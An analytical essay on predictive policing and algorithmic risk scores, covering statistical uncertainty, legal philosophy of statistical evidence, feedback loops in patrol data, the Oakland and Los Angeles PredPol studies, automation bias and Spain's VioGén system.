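A 30% score is compatible with either outcome. A single case can refute only a score of 0% or 100%, but it can provide a little evidence about other scores. Suppose a man with a 30% score is never involved in a shooting, and someone claims that his risk was really 10%. His chance of avoiding a shooting was 90% if that claim is right and 70% if the score is right, so the outcome favours the lower figure by only 9 to 7.

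An officer who follows ten people with 30% scores won't learn much more. If the scores are exactly right, she should expect three of them to be involved in a shooting, but there is a 15% chance that at most one will be.

The uncertainty shrinks slowly as cases accumulate. If n people each have a probability p of being involved, the observed share will typically differ from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n) by chance. This is the standard error. For 100 people with a 30% score, it is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The observed share will fall within two standard errors about 95% of the time, which here means between 21 and 39 people involved. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point would take 2,100 people. The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but one feud can lead to several shootings among people who know each other, so the real uncertainty is larger.

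Face matches are easier to refute than risk scores, because a good alibi can show that a match is wrong. A man with a risk score has nothing like an alibi. He can show that the police entered someone else's arrest under his name, but he can't use his later conduct to prove that a risk score of 30% was too high.

### One man in two groups

A person's score also depends on which group the model compares him with. In an invented example, a 23-year-old man has two arrests and a steady job. Of 1,000 men his age with two arrests, 100 were later involved in a shooting, which suggests a risk of 10%. Of 2,000 men in his neighbourhood with steady jobs, 20 were involved, which suggests a risk of 1%. Both counts are correct, and he belongs to both groups. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such groups the reference-class problem.

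One natural response is to look only at men who belong to both groups, but there may be too few of them to estimate the risk reliably. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. Suppose police have records on only 12 such men, none of whom was involved in a shooting. If their true risk were 10%, there would still be a 28% chance of seeing no shootings among the 12, so we can't tell from the records whether 10% or 1% is nearer the truth. Adding another fact or two about the man may leave him as the only member of the group.

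Real groups can contain differences of this kind. Hung and Yen cite research on Chicago which found that Black residents outside majority-Black neighbourhoods had very different murder rates from Black residents as a whole. An average for all Black residents would therefore be misleading about those living outside majority-Black neighbourhoods.

A statistical model has the same problem, because its designers choose the comparison when they decide which facts to include. When Chicago's researchers dropped gang affiliation and narcotics arrests from their model, they changed the comparison for everyone on the list. Good calibration can't show which choice was right for a particular person, because a model that gives the invented man 10% and one that gives him 1% could both be well calibrated across the people they score.

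### Can statistics alone justify action against someone?

Even if everyone agreed on the probability assigned to a person, it might not be the right kind of evidence to use against him. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) introduces this debate with its usual example, a pair of cases in which a bus causes harm. In the first, an eyewitness who is about 70% reliable says that the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the second, nobody identified the bus, but the company runs 70% of the buses in the area. The two pieces of evidence seem equally strong, yet courts readily accept the eyewitness's testimony and tend to distrust the market share.

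The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought the difference was causal. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), she argued that evidence against an individual must have an appropriate causal connection to the fact it is supposed to prove. The witness, if right, says "Blue Bus" because a Blue Bus vehicle was there, whereas the accident had no such effect on the company's market share.

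Risk scores are hard to defend on this view, because a future shooting can't have caused a past arrest. Thomson also allowed the evidence to be a cause of the crime, as a motive can be. A record of a continuing feud might therefore qualify, but a person's age at latest arrest is a much weaker candidate.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher ask instead what would have happened if the conclusion had been false. A belief is "sensitive" if the person would not have held it had it been false. If another company's bus had caused the harm, the witness would probably have said so, but the market share would still have pointed to Blue Bus. The legal scholar Michael Pardo prefers safety, which roughly means that the belief could not easily have been wrong. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019), Enoch and Spectre defend sensitivity against him, but they doubt that theories of knowledge should decide legal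 policy.

*Sense and "Sensitivity"* (Enoch and Fisher, 2015) develops a practical argument against relying on group statistics, alongside the one about knowledge. People have less reason to obey the law if courts punish them on evidence that would be the same however they behaved. Chicago's scores are an extreme example, because for more than two years they did not change, no matter what people did.

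The main reply is that all evidence is probabilistic. The witness's 70% reliability is a statistic about how often such witnesses are right. Nobody can be certain that she saw the bus properly, so even the causal connection is only probable. Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that evidence that seems to be about an individual also rests on generalisations. This is a good answer to anyone who would reject evidence merely because it comes with a number, since rejecting all such evidence would rule out DNA matches.

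The reply is less convincing about what the accused can do to challenge the evidence. A lawyer can ask the witness how far away she was standing and whether it was dark. The bus company can dispute its market share, but that would give the court no evidence about the bus that caused the harm. Geddes, in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, makes a related argument that even a transparent and unbiased algorithm can weaken the legitimacy of a criminal court's decision, because it replaces knowledge of the defendant's own intentions and reasons with features he shares with past offenders.

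Face matches complicate the distinction. If a match is right, the suspect's face produced the image, so the evidence has the causal connection that Thomson required, but if it is wrong, the image came from another person's face. The officer may see the same candidate with the same score in both cases, and she needs error rates to judge which is more likely. She can therefore use a causal requirement to identify what kind of evidence she has, but not to decide how far to trust it.

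### Evidence that depends on injustice

Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, think that sensitivity is the wrong test for police deployment. Officers patrol big public events because trouble is more likely there. That seems reasonable, although the prediction is not sensitive, since officers would go even if no trouble occurred. Loi and colleagues ask instead whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar society without the relevant injustice.

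They compare two imaginary systems that both send police disproportionately to minority neighbourhoods. One forecasts crime from historical records. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city, and searches the nearby footage when someone reports a violent crime. The cameras would work equally well in a just society, but the forecasts fail that test. Historical records help predict crime partly because segregation and disinvestment concentrated poverty, and with it crime, in certain places. Without that history, the locations of past crimes would often be a poor guide to future ones.

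Some forecasts pass, such as a forecast of pickpocketing in stations. Stations attract pickpockets because they are crowded, which would be true in a just society too. Loi and colleagues also accept predictions based on a recent run of break-ins on one block, but they object to PredPol because it relies on long-standing patterns of crime. In PredPol's formula, the contribution from recent burglaries would probably pass, while much of the background rate would fail. Marsan's finding that contagion explained very little of Chicago's crime would then count against the forecasts' fairness as well as their accuracy.

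Evidence that fails the test may still be true. Loi and colleagues conclude that police should be more cautious about using such evidence punitively, which for them generally includes sending patrols. They think failing the test can strengthen the case for using the same evidence to help people, for example by improving street lighting or paying for mediation.

One objection is that nobody can observe the society in the test. The test's proponents answer that reasonable confidence about causes is enough. That answer is convincing for evidence from a camera but less convincing for a criminal record, because it is hard to say how much reoffending would remain in a just society. The test also does not measure how strong the evidence is. Matching a face to camera footage should pass, but in the search of ten million people described above, ten of the eleven candidates were innocent.

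### Patrols, stops and arrests

A captain deciding where to send a patrol only needs to know that a burglary is more likely on one street than on another, even if both risks are tiny. An arrest needs strong evidence against a particular person, and ranking him above everyone else isn't enough.

American law broadly follows this distinction. Officers can patrol a public street without suspecting anyone, but they need reasonable suspicion to stop a person and probable cause to arrest one. Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson of the University of Virginia wrote in Salon in 2026 that these standards reflect society's judgment about how much uncertainty is acceptable. But vendors or police agencies set the software's thresholds, usually out of public view. In Baltimore in 2025, officers drew their weapons on a 17-year-old and handcuffed him after a camera system mistook his bag of crisps for a gun.

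A forecast about a place provides very little evidence about any one person in it. Suppose a map square has a 1.5% chance of a burglary today, 300 people will pass through it, and at most one of them is a burglar. The average chance that any one of them will commit the burglary is 1 in 20,000. An officer may have good reason to drive past because of the forecast, but has almost no reason to stop a particular pedestrian because of it.

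Patrols can still harm people. Loi and colleagues note that innocent residents run a greater risk of being stopped, searched or killed when more police are present. A department that sends patrols on weak evidence therefore needs to make sure its officers don't treat the forecast as grounds for suspicion once they arrive.

The same applies to the 5,075 people flagged in the first example. If the police offered them all help finding work, 4,995 offers would go to people who were not going to commit the offence, but offering the help might still be a reasonable use of money. If officers stopped and searched them all, they would search about 62 people who were not going to commit the offence for every one who was.

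A face match can justify an hour of desk work even if the candidate has only a 9% chance of being the right man, because a detective may rule him out without contacting him. A match alone does not justify an arrest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to mistaken matches, as of March 2026.

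## Why do wrong predictions often look correct in police data?

Police usually check a forecast against their own records, and officers following the forecast write some of those records. Even a worthless forecast can therefore look accurate. By contrast, evidence from outside police records, such as an alibi, can refute a face match.

### Predictions that bring about their own truth

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, break the idea into four elements:

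- Someone treats the prediction as credible.
- Someone acts on it.
- The predicted outcome, or the way people measure it, is sensitive to that action.
- The outcome comes about because of the action.

A prediction can meet this definition even if the outcome would have happened anyway. King and Mertens compare such a prediction to a careless bonfire, which still causes a forest fire even if lightning would soon have started one.

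Acting on a prediction can change what people do, or only what someone records. A teacher who expects a pupil to do well might set harder exercises, and the pupil might learn more from them. Or she might mark the same essay more generously, which raises the grade without changing the work. King and Mertens call the first effect "substantive" and the second "interpretive". Many policing examples are interpretive. People in a flagged street behave as they did before, but more officers are there to see it, so recorded crime goes up.

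Arrest records can change greatly when police change what they enforce. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018), a political science dissertation, cites research on arrests in New York for possessing marijuana in public. These rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after the police changed their enforcement strategy. Officers who patrolled public housing recorded no such arrests in 1994 and 3,769 in 2003, though people had presumably smoked there in 1994 too. Forecasting software did not cause this rise, but a model trained on the arrests would have treated public housing as a new centre of drug crime.

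King and Mertens use the term "process mistake" for treating something as independent of your own activity when your activity influences it. A police captain makes this mistake if she thinks of a street's recorded crime as a fact about the street, like its length, when it depends partly on how many officers she sends there. She does not intend to raise the figure and may not know that she has.

It is then hard to hold anyone responsible, because the analyst can say she only made a forecast and the captain can say he only responded to it. The mistake is easier to miss when the two work separately, as they did in Chicago and as some business advice recommends.

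### Two captains and a software bug

King and Mertens imagine two police captains in the same city. Both receive daily forecasts of crime hotspots from the same data scientists, and both believe them. Then a software update introduces a bug that makes the forecasts essentially random.

Captain Deployment sends extra officers to the flagged areas. Captain Rotation keeps the number of officers in each area the same and uses the forecasts only to share out the hard work of patrolling hotspots. After a month, she sees that the flagged areas had no more crime than the others. This is an error signal, an observation from which the user of a prediction can learn that something went wrong. She can complain to the data scientists or stop using the forecasts.

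Captain Deployment gets no such warning. Her extra officers made arrests and wrote reports in the flagged areas, so those areas recorded more crime than similar ones nearby. She may be pleased with the software. King and Mertens call this "errors without error signals".

A third captain, Captain Avoidance, sends officers away from the flagged areas to reduce their stress. Little crime is recorded there, so she also notices that the forecasts were wrong. All three captains had equally bad forecasts, but only the one who used them in the ordinary way had no reason to doubt them.

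Captain Deployment compares the forecasts with the crime figures, as a careful manager should, and becomes more confident in random numbers. King and Mertens call this a credibility feedback loop, in which the forecasts may stay the same but she relies on them more each month. If the data scientists also use her crime figures to update the model, the forecasts themselves change, which is an outcome feedback loop. A police force could stop one loop without stopping the other.

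The risk of a self-fulfilling forecast depends heavily on the type of crime. The example works best for offences that officers discover themselves. An extra patrol may well find more people carrying drugs, but it is unlikely to find many more burglaries, because police usually learn of those from the victims. The patrol might even scare burglars away, in which case Captain Deployment would see less crime than the software forecast.

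### Two districts with the same amount of crime

An invented example shows how an outcome feedback loop works. Districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but past policing has left 60 records in A and 40 in B. The police have one patrol, which finds and logs one crime a day wherever it goes. The table shows the records after 100 days under three ways of choosing where to send it.

| How the police choose | Records in A | Records in B | A's share |
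| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the district with more records | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| At random, in proportion to records | 120 on average | 80 on average | 60% on average |
| Each district on alternate days | 110 | 90 | 55% |

If the patrol always goes to the district with more records, it goes to A every day and never visits B. The forecasts would look accurate in an audit, because the software named A as the place to find crime on 100 days and officers found crime there on all 100. Crime also happened in B every day, but the police have no record of it because no officers were there.

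Sending the patrol at random in proportion to the records doesn't correct the error either, although it seems fairer because B gets 40% of the visits at the start. If A has a share s of N records, the next record has a probability s of coming from A. The expected number of records in A is then sN + s, out of N + 1 in total, which is still a share of s. A's expected share therefore stays at 60%, however many records the patrol adds.

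Only the alternating patrol moves the share towards the true figure of 50%, because where it goes no longer depends on the old records. Even then, new records take a long time to dilute the old ones.

### What the urn model proves

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies the random version of this process with a Pólya urn, a standard tool in probability theory. The urn holds a red ball for each crime record in district A and a black ball for each one in B. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the patrol to the matching district, and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

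When the two districts have equal crime rates, A's share of the balls eventually settles at a value that depends partly on chance. This value follows a Beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With 60 red and 40 black balls, the average final share is 60%, and most runs end between 50% and 70%. With 6 and 4 balls, the average is also 60%, but the results vary much more, and B ends up with the majority in about one run in four. A police force that starts with few records could therefore become convinced of a difference that arose purely by chance.

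Unequal crime rates produce a more dramatic result. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime on each visit to A and an 11% chance in B. Ensign and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the urn sends every patrol to B. The probability that the next new record comes from A is:

(records in A × 0.10) ÷ (records in A × 0.10 + records in B × 0.11)

If both districts start with 50 records, this probability is 47.6%, which is also A's true share of the crime. The process would be harmless if it stopped there. But once A has 47.6% of the records, it gets only 47.6% of the patrols, so its share of new records drops to 45.2% and keeps falling towards zero.

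This theorem describes the direction of the drift, which can be extremely slow. If crime rates differ by one percentage point and each district starts with 50 records, one patrol a day would typically take about 4,000 years to produce a two-to-one split. The drift is faster if crime rates differ more, or if the software discards old records, as PredPol's did by using a limited window of past data.

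#### Crimes that residents report

Ensign and colleagues separate "discovered" incidents, which officers find, from "reported" incidents, which residents phone in. Reports can arrive from a district that no patrol visited, so they pull the forecast back towards the truth. If reports and discoveries both feed the model, A's share settles at:

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √(((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ)

Here λ is A's true share of crime, and κ is the two districts' combined rate of reported crime divided by the difference between their rates of discovered crime, after weighting each source by its importance in the data.

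Suppose the crime rates are 10% in A and 20% in B, and the model gives the two sources equal weight. Then λ is 1/3 and κ is 0.15 ÷ 0.05, or 3. The formula gives 2 − √3, so A gets about 27% of the patrols when it should get 33%. Without the reports, A's share would eventually fall to zero.

Reports remove most of the error in this example, but Ensign and colleagues stress that they don't remove all of it. The choice of data matters more here than the algorithm's remaining flaw. A burglary forecast based mainly on victims' calls is much less prone to runaway feedback than a drug possession forecast based on arrests.

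The calculation assumes that residents report crime equally well in both places, but there is evidence against this. Isaac cites a study of 26 large American cities in which a 10% increase in police officers per person was associated with a 1.54% increase in the reporting rate for household thefts. He also cites research on Milwaukee, where residents of minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. Policing can therefore raise or lower the number of calls from the public, as well as affect arrests.

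#### A correction, and what it needs

Ensign and colleagues also use the urn model to propose a remedy. If patrols go to A on 90% of days and to B on 10%, the police should expect to find nine times as many crimes in A even if the two areas are identical. The remedy is to discard 90% of the crimes that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. If each visit finds one crime, 1,000 days produce 900 discoveries in A and 100 in B, and 90 remain from each after the cut. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled. Crimes reported by residents don't need this correction, because the reports don't depend on where the patrol went.

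The police can apply this correction without access to the software's inner workings, since it changes only the data they put in. But they need to know how likely a patrol was to visit each place, and that likelihood must never be zero. In the example where the patrol always went to A, it made no discoveries in B that the correction could use. Ensign and colleagues also warn that their solution might fail if discovered and reported crime don't reflect true crime.

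### Oakland's drug records

The urn model's real-world numbers come from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which simulated what PredPol's published algorithm would do with drug crime in Oakland, California. Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because information about it exists outside police records. They estimated how many drug users lived in each square of a grid by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matches the city's real make-up.

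Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police records were concentrated around West Oakland and International Boulevard, which had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. Most residents of both neighbourhoods were non-white and had low incomes.

Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. It mostly flagged places that were already over-represented in the police records. Police would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal and the algorithm was given no information about race.

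That part of the study assumed that extra patrols would find no extra crime. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac increased the number of crimes in each flagged square by 20% and fed the larger numbers back into the algorithm. Over the year, the gap between its predictions for flagged and unflagged squares grew wider than it had without the extra crimes.

The 20% was an assumption, not a measurement of what Oakland's officers would have found. The simulation shows that the algorithm amplifies any increase that patrols cause, but not how large that increase is in practice, or whether there is one. The Markup (2021) also pointed out that the study did not use predictions that PredPol had supplied to a police force. Few independent researchers had tested such software on real predictions, because the companies had not released their raw data.

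PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime. Isaac later cited emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a lobbyist for the company listed drug crime among the offences PredPol could predict. Other critics said that people don't always take drugs at home, so a map of where users live is a poor map of drug crime. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the Oakland incidents involved possession, and that research suggests most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or social settings. She added that the feedback result would hold even if the map of users were wrong.

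She is right about the feedback result, because that simulation doesn't use the map. But the claim that Oakland's records were badly skewed depends on the map. A gap of 200 to 1 is too large for smoking away from home to explain entirely, though dealing in public places might explain some of it.

Ensign and colleagues used the same data to run PredPol's model 300 times over a simulated year for pairs of Oakland districts. In one pair, the district with more drug use should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but the model's predictions varied widely between runs and did not settle at that figure. When they discarded a share of the discovered crimes, the predictions stayed around the right value but were still noisy.

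Recent simulations show more varied effects. *FairSense* (2025) models the same loop with artificial crimes and sends extra police each day to the 50 locations with the highest forecasts. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used real crime data from Baltimore to compare three systems, including PredPol. Racial bias grew over time in most scenarios, but in some it shrank because recorded crime moved to other neighbourhoods and the simulated patrols followed. Gaps between neighbourhoods widened more steadily, especially with PredPol and with a hotspot map based on recent crimes. The study limited the length of the simulation because a longer run would have made it impossible to separate the effect of feedback from real changes in where crime happened. A police force would have the same difficulty and less control over its data.

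### The people nobody stopped

PredPol took its formula from seismology, but the two fields collect data differently. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes an explanation that the method suits earthquakes better than policing because "you have seismographs everywhere". A burglary victim who calls the police creates a record, somewhat as a seismograph does, but police usually have no record of a man quietly carrying a gun unless an officer stops him.

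Computer scientists call this the problem of selective labels. A label is the true outcome for a case, such as whether a driver had a gun. Labels are selective when people learn the outcome only in cases where they decided to act. Ensign and colleagues note that the problem also occurs outside policing. For example, an employer sees how well the people it hires perform, but not how the applicants it rejected would have done.

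In an invented example, software flags 100 of the 1,000 drivers who pass a checkpoint. Officers search only those 100 and find ten guns. The table shows two cities where this could happen.

| | Guns among the 100 searched | Guns among the 900 not searched | Share of all guns found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northtown | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| Southtown | 10 | 90 | 10% |

In Northtown the software is good, because a driver it flags is ten times as likely to have a gun as one it doesn't. In Southtown it is useless, because officers could have found as many guns by searching 100 drivers at random. But the police records in the two cities are identical, with 100 searches, ten guns and 90 false positives. Neither city's records include the false negatives, the armed drivers whom the software failed to flag.

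An officer who searches only the drivers that the software flags can't know how many of the other drivers had guns. Searching more flagged drivers won't tell her, because the missing information is about the drivers who weren't flagged. If she finds ten guns, she might reasonably take them as proof that the software works.

King and Mertens give a medical example in which the missing outcome can never be observed. A test predicts that a patient in a coma will do badly, so doctors withdraw life support and the patient dies, as predicted. Nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered, and even a hundred such deaths would not show that the test is accurate. Police are in a better position because they can send some patrols to unflagged places or ask residents about unreported crimes.

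### When a good forecast looks wrong

Police use forecasts in the hope of preventing the crimes they predict. If they succeed, an accurate forecast will look wrong. Suppose a map square would have had ten burglaries and the software predicts ten. Patrols scare off four burglars, so the records show six burglaries. An analyst who compared the forecast with the records would conclude that the software had overestimated burglaries by two-thirds. If the software then used the lower figure, it might send the patrols elsewhere, and the burglars could come back.

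The crimes that patrols discover can also offset the ones they prevent, so that neither effect shows in the total. If the same patrols make four drug arrests in the square, total recorded crime is ten, and the forecast looks perfect when checked against that total. But the software did not predict any drug crime, and four of the burglaries it predicted never happened.

Field evidence suggests that patrols in forecast areas prevent some crime. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) collected data on prediction box locations, crimes and arrests in a large urban area, and used features of the policy to isolate the effect of sending police to the boxes. The extra police presence reduced serious property crime. Ratcliffe (2020) reports that patrols in marked cars reduced property crime in a Philadelphia experiment, though the areas were so small that effects were hard to establish statistically.

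Crime also fell in a Los Angeles trial. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports an average fall of 7.4% when officers used PredPol's boxes and 3.5% when they used boxes chosen by human analysts. It adds that the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm's boxes did better. PredPol's claim that its boxes made patrols twice as effective is less cautious.

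These results are evidence against the idea that every forecast fulfils itself. They also mean that a force can't tell from a fall in recorded crime whether its forecast was right. It would need to know what would have happened without the patrols.

### What happened to arrests in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles trial is also the main evidence that a real deployment did not shift arrests towards minorities. It tested forecasts of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. The boxes came from either the algorithm or an analyst, selected at random each day, and the officers did not know which. Brantingham and colleagues compared arrests on 249 algorithm days and 261 analyst days.

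Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of the people arrested, either across whole divisions or inside the boxes. On algorithm days, total arrests in each division stayed about the same or fell slightly, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, which they attribute to the higher level of crime in the algorithm's boxes. When they divided arrests by crimes, the difference mostly disappeared or reversed.

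| Arrests per 100 crimes inside the boxes | Analyst days | Algorithm days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 |

This is good evidence that replacing an analyst with an algorithm did not cause a large, immediate change in who was arrested. It is also roughly what the urn model predicts, because these forecasts relied on crimes that are mostly reported by victims. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted if a force applies the method to arrests or to offences where officers have more discretion.

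But the trial could not have detected a feedback loop that built up over months. It randomly assigned days, not whole districts, to the algorithm or the analyst, so a crime logged on an algorithm day went into the same police records that the analyst could consult the next morning. If patrols were distorting those records, they would have distorted both sets of maps, and comparing the maps would not have revealed the distortion.

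Dividing arrests by crimes may also hide the effect of extra police attention. If that attention leads officers to discover more offences and make more arrests, both numbers rise and the ratio may hardly change. The count included all types of crime, not only the burglaries and car crimes that victims report. The trial also does not show that arrests were fair to begin with, because an analyst's map may send officers to the same neighbourhoods. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this, and they had no data on stops that did not end in an arrest.

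Isaac disputes the study's conclusion and points out that Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol. He converted the arrests inside the boxes into rates per 100,000 residents of each ethnic group. He found that the rate for Black residents rose significantly on algorithm days, with a 122% rise in Southwest, but found no significant change for Latino or white residents.

Isaac's statistical test is seriously flawed because he ran it on arrest rates instead of the number of people arrested. Suppose police arrest two people on analyst days and six on algorithm days, from a group of 5,000 residents. That difference could easily be chance. The rates per 100,000 residents are 40 and 120, and a test that treats them as counts of people will show overwhelming evidence of a difference. Converting to rates can't reveal a larger increase either, because the population is the same on both kinds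 of day. Isaac's result therefore doesn't overturn the original finding, although the lack of a statistically significant difference in the original doesn't prove that there was no effect.

Isaac's better point is that over 41% of arrests in Foothill while the division used the software were for "quality of life" offences such as loitering and drug possession, and only 10.7% were for property crimes. Arrests for loitering would not feed back into a model that uses only reports of burglary and car crime, so its forecasts might stay sound. But an officer who makes several drug arrests in a box may still think the software was right to send her there.

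## Do police officers defer to algorithms?

Police officers vary in how much they defer to algorithms. Some accept nearly every score, some leave the software running and ignore it, and others trust it more when it agrees with them. The clearest experiments on deference tested pilots, students and volunteers, while most research on police relies on interviews, or on acceptance rates that can't show why an officer accepted an output.

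An officer defers to an algorithm when she accepts its score without looking at the file, which leaves her unable to catch a mistake. If she reads the file and reaches the same conclusion herself, she has followed the score without deferring to it. To tell the two apart, researchers need cases in which the output is wrong and the officer has evidence that shows it.

### Pilots, students and false alarms

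In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka used flight simulators to study automation bias, the term they used for relying on a computer's prompt instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. In *Automation Bias* (1998), they and two colleagues tested 25 commercial pilots. At one point a display falsely warned of an engine fire while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. The pilots generally shut the engine down, and many later remembered seeing signs of a fire that had not been there.

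*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who had a computer aid with students who did not. Both groups had gauges that were always right. Students with the aid missed about 40% of the events it failed to mention, while students without an aid missed about 3% of those events. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

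None of these people were police officers, and the result could be stronger or weaker in police work. An officer rarely has a gauge that is always right, so she may find it harder to catch a mistake. But she may also have seen the software fail before, which could make her more careful.

### A label can change how alike two faces look

An officer who reviews a face match is supposed to be a second check on the software. *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested how independent that check is. In the experiment, 376 volunteers, not police, rated how similar two faces were. Some first saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed was an earlier decision by a computer or another human. Others saw no label.

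The labels moved the ratings by about one step on the response scale. They changed how much similarity volunteers required before calling two faces a match, but did not make volunteers worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones.

In an invented example, a reviewer working alone accepts 80 of 100 correct matches and 10 of 100 false ones. When she knows that the software has matched each pair, she accepts 90 of the correct matches and 20 of the false ones. By the usual statistical measure, she is as good at telling faces apart as before, but she approves twice as many false matches. A police reviewer normally sees only pairs the software has put forward, so the pressure is always towards accepting.

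Volunteers said they trusted the computer more than the human, but the two influenced them equally. So the scientific authority of software can't fully explain why people defer to it, and a colleague who says "that's him" may mislead a reviewer just as much. Hiding the software's or colleague's decision until the reviewer has made her own would address both problems.

### "Cognitive surrender" to a chatbot

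Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave studied reliance on a newer tool, the AI chatbot, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). Across three experiments, 1,372 participants answered reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, participants with the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than those without it when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors. In the third experiment, paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback improved their performance, but their accuracy still rose and fell with the chatbot's.

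Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Vagle uses the same term in his essay on police accountability. But the experiments did not involve policing. Unlike a risk score, a chatbot offers a fluent argument for its answer, and few participants had professional experience of such puzzles to weigh against the chatbot's argument. The study is better evidence about an officer who asks a chatbot to summarise a case file than about one who receives a map of hotspots.

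### Spain's domestic violence scores

Spanish police officers accept the risk score from a system called VioGén about 95% of the time, according to officials cited in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). This is the best-known figure on police deference to algorithms. Police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer answers questions such as whether the attacker used a weapon or showed controlling behaviour, and the software assigns a risk level. Women at higher levels receive more protection, such as regular patrols near their homes. Police train officers to overrule the score when the evidence justifies it.

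The 95% figure dates back to 2014. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) attributes it to a study from that year, and Eticas (2024), which audited VioGen from outside, traces it to 2014 research by Zurita Bayona. The officials who spoke to the newspaper a decade later may have been repeating it, so it may not describe the version of VioGen that police use now.

An acceptance rate is also weak evidence of whether officers checked the scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in each of two cities 100 of 1,000 scores are too low and officers raise 50 scores. In the first city, 45 of the raised scores had been too low. In the second, only five had, as would be expected if officers had picked scores at random. Both cities have an acceptance rate of 95%, but officers corrected nearly half of the mistakes in the first and one in twenty in the second. *El Estado algorítmico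 y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) discusses VioGén as a case of automation bias, but a 95% acceptance rate alone can't establish that it is one.

The rules for changing scores make the figure harder to interpret. AlgorithmWatch says officers can raise a score by hand. If they could not also lower one, every score an officer thought was too high would count as accepted.

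Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which took effect on 30 June 2025, introduced the current version, VioGén 2. After the first assessment, the software rates the risk as low, medium, high or extreme. An officer may raise this level if signs that the form does not cover suggest that the woman needs more protection, but may not lower it. An officer who thinks the level is too high can still look for a wrong answer on the form, because police may fill it in again within 72 hours, before they send the final version to the court.

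The instruction also removes the old bottom level, "no appreciable risk", because some women in that group later suffered serious attacks. It tells officers to check information with several sources and to mark as few answers as possible "unknown". The software does not learn from new cases or change its own thresholds. The officer formally makes the final decision, "in agreement or disagreement" with the software, but at this stage she can directly enter a disagreement only by raising the risk level.

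This rule is defensible because underestimating a woman's risk can lead to her death. The New York Times reported that partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that the software had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. The scores may still have been informative. About 85% of active cases had such ratings in November 2024, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). If the share was similar when the killings happened, women with higher scores were about four times as likely to be killed as the others, even though they received more protection. Officers therefore had good reason to take the scores seriously, but a low score was a poor reason to stop asking questions.

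### Officers who ignore the software

Interviews with British police give a very different impression from the Spanish figure. For *The 'uberization of policing'*, Sandhu and Fussey (2020) interviewed 40 people in four large UK police organisations in 2017 and 2019, including patrol officers, detectives, analysts and people who designed the software. One chief inspector hoped that officers' phones would soon direct them to hotspots, much as the Uber app directs drivers to passengers.

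Many of the officers who had used such tools were unimpressed. A detective inspector had tried software that predicted domestic violence and found that it mostly named people she already expected to see. A head of digital policing had the same reaction to forecasts that shoplifting would happen in shopping centres. Others worried about the data. One said that a model using stop and search records would direct police to young black men, because officers already stop them disproportionately. Another described the feedback loop as "hotspots get hotter". Some officers said they would switch the software off, while others planned to leave it on but rarely follow it.

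The chief inspector and a software developer had expected this. They proposed giving officers points for visiting a hotspot and more points for completing a task there, and then publishing the scores.

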